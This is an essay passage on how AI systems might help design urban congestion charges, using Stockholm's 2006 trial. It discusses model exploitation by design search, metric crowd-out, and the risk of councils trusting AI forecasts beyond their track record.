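With 200,000 trips into the zone on each of 250 working days, a £5 charge would raise £250 million a year before running costs if drivers didn't change their habits. It would raise £200 million with 20% fewer trips and £175 million with 30% fewer. A program can verify every multiplication, but the fall in trips is a forecast, and if it is wrong, the revenue estimate will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

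Search would help most with the design. Ten possible boundaries, twenty prices, ten sets of charging hours and five lists of exemptions make 10,000 combinations. If the traffic model takes a minute for each, one computer can evaluate them all in a week, while a planning team might compare a handful. But the search would favour any design that exploits a gap in the model. If the model leaves out side streets, a boundary that pushes thousands of cars into them will look like an excellent way to reduce traffic. The planners would need to test the leading designs with a different model and show them to people who know the streets.

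Stockholm's experience suggests that models can be good enough for this. The city tried its charge from January to July 2006, and traffic into the zone fell by about a fifth. When the trial ended, most of the traffic returned, which was strong evidence that the charge had caused the fall. In *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (2013), Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues compared the results with the earlier forecasts. The traffic model had predicted the main changes well enough for planners to draw the right conclusions, and had done considerably better than experts' unaided judgement. Its main failure was not predicting how much queues would shrink.

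The trial also increased support for the charge, from about a third of residents beforehand to just over half of voters in the referendum that followed. Some opponents had evidently disagreed about facts that better evidence could settle, such as whether the charge would work. Others knew exactly what the charge did and still objected to paying for roads they had used for free, or to the effect on particular neighbourhoods.

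So a composite could beat a planning department at finding designs, catching errors in the calculations and forecasting the first few months. It could also clarify the dispute over values by discarding every design that another beats on all the agreed measures, and showing what the council would give up by choosing each of the rest. Rubrics or a debate between models might reveal a group that the plan had overlooked. The council would still have to decide how much each group's losses matter, how much risk to accept over effects that nobody can forecast, and whether the city should charge for its streets at all. A system could propose answers and might persuade people to accept them, but their approval would not show that the answers were right.

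### Will the measurable parts crowd out the rest?

A faster planning department might use its extra time to talk to residents, or to further improve whatever the model measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employees in 1991. If a job has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, stronger rewards for that task draw effort away from the other. Their theory applies to a composite if its developers and users get credit for measurable gains. For example, a congestion charge tuned to save the most travel time might discourage older people from visiting friends, an effect that road sensors would not record.

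The choice of policies can shift in the same way. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that behavioural scientists, themselves included, had concentrated on nudges aimed at individuals and drawn attention away from taxes, regulation and other changes to the system. Nudges are attractive partly because a trial can test them quickly. If AI speeds up the development of testable policies but does little for others, governments may adopt more of the testable ones, even when their effects are small.

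A system's success with the measurable parts may also lead people to trust it too much on the others. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge, and the analysts they describe carried their confidence in short-term judgements over to long-term ones. After 200 accurate traffic forecasts, a council could likewise give the system's view on how the charge will affect the city in 20 years more weight than the record supports. Companies already sell such systems to help with decisions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of Mantic's competitors, suggests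 that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them.

Evidence that AI has already distorted policy in this way is scarce, and measurement can also protect the people a policy affects. Before Stockholm's trial, for example, both sides could claim whatever they liked about traffic. The danger is greatest when a system combines everything into one score, because anything without a number then counts as zero. A council can reduce this danger by listing unmeasured effects as separate items in the decision. It can also ask for the system's track record on each kind of question, which would be blank for effects 20 years ahead.
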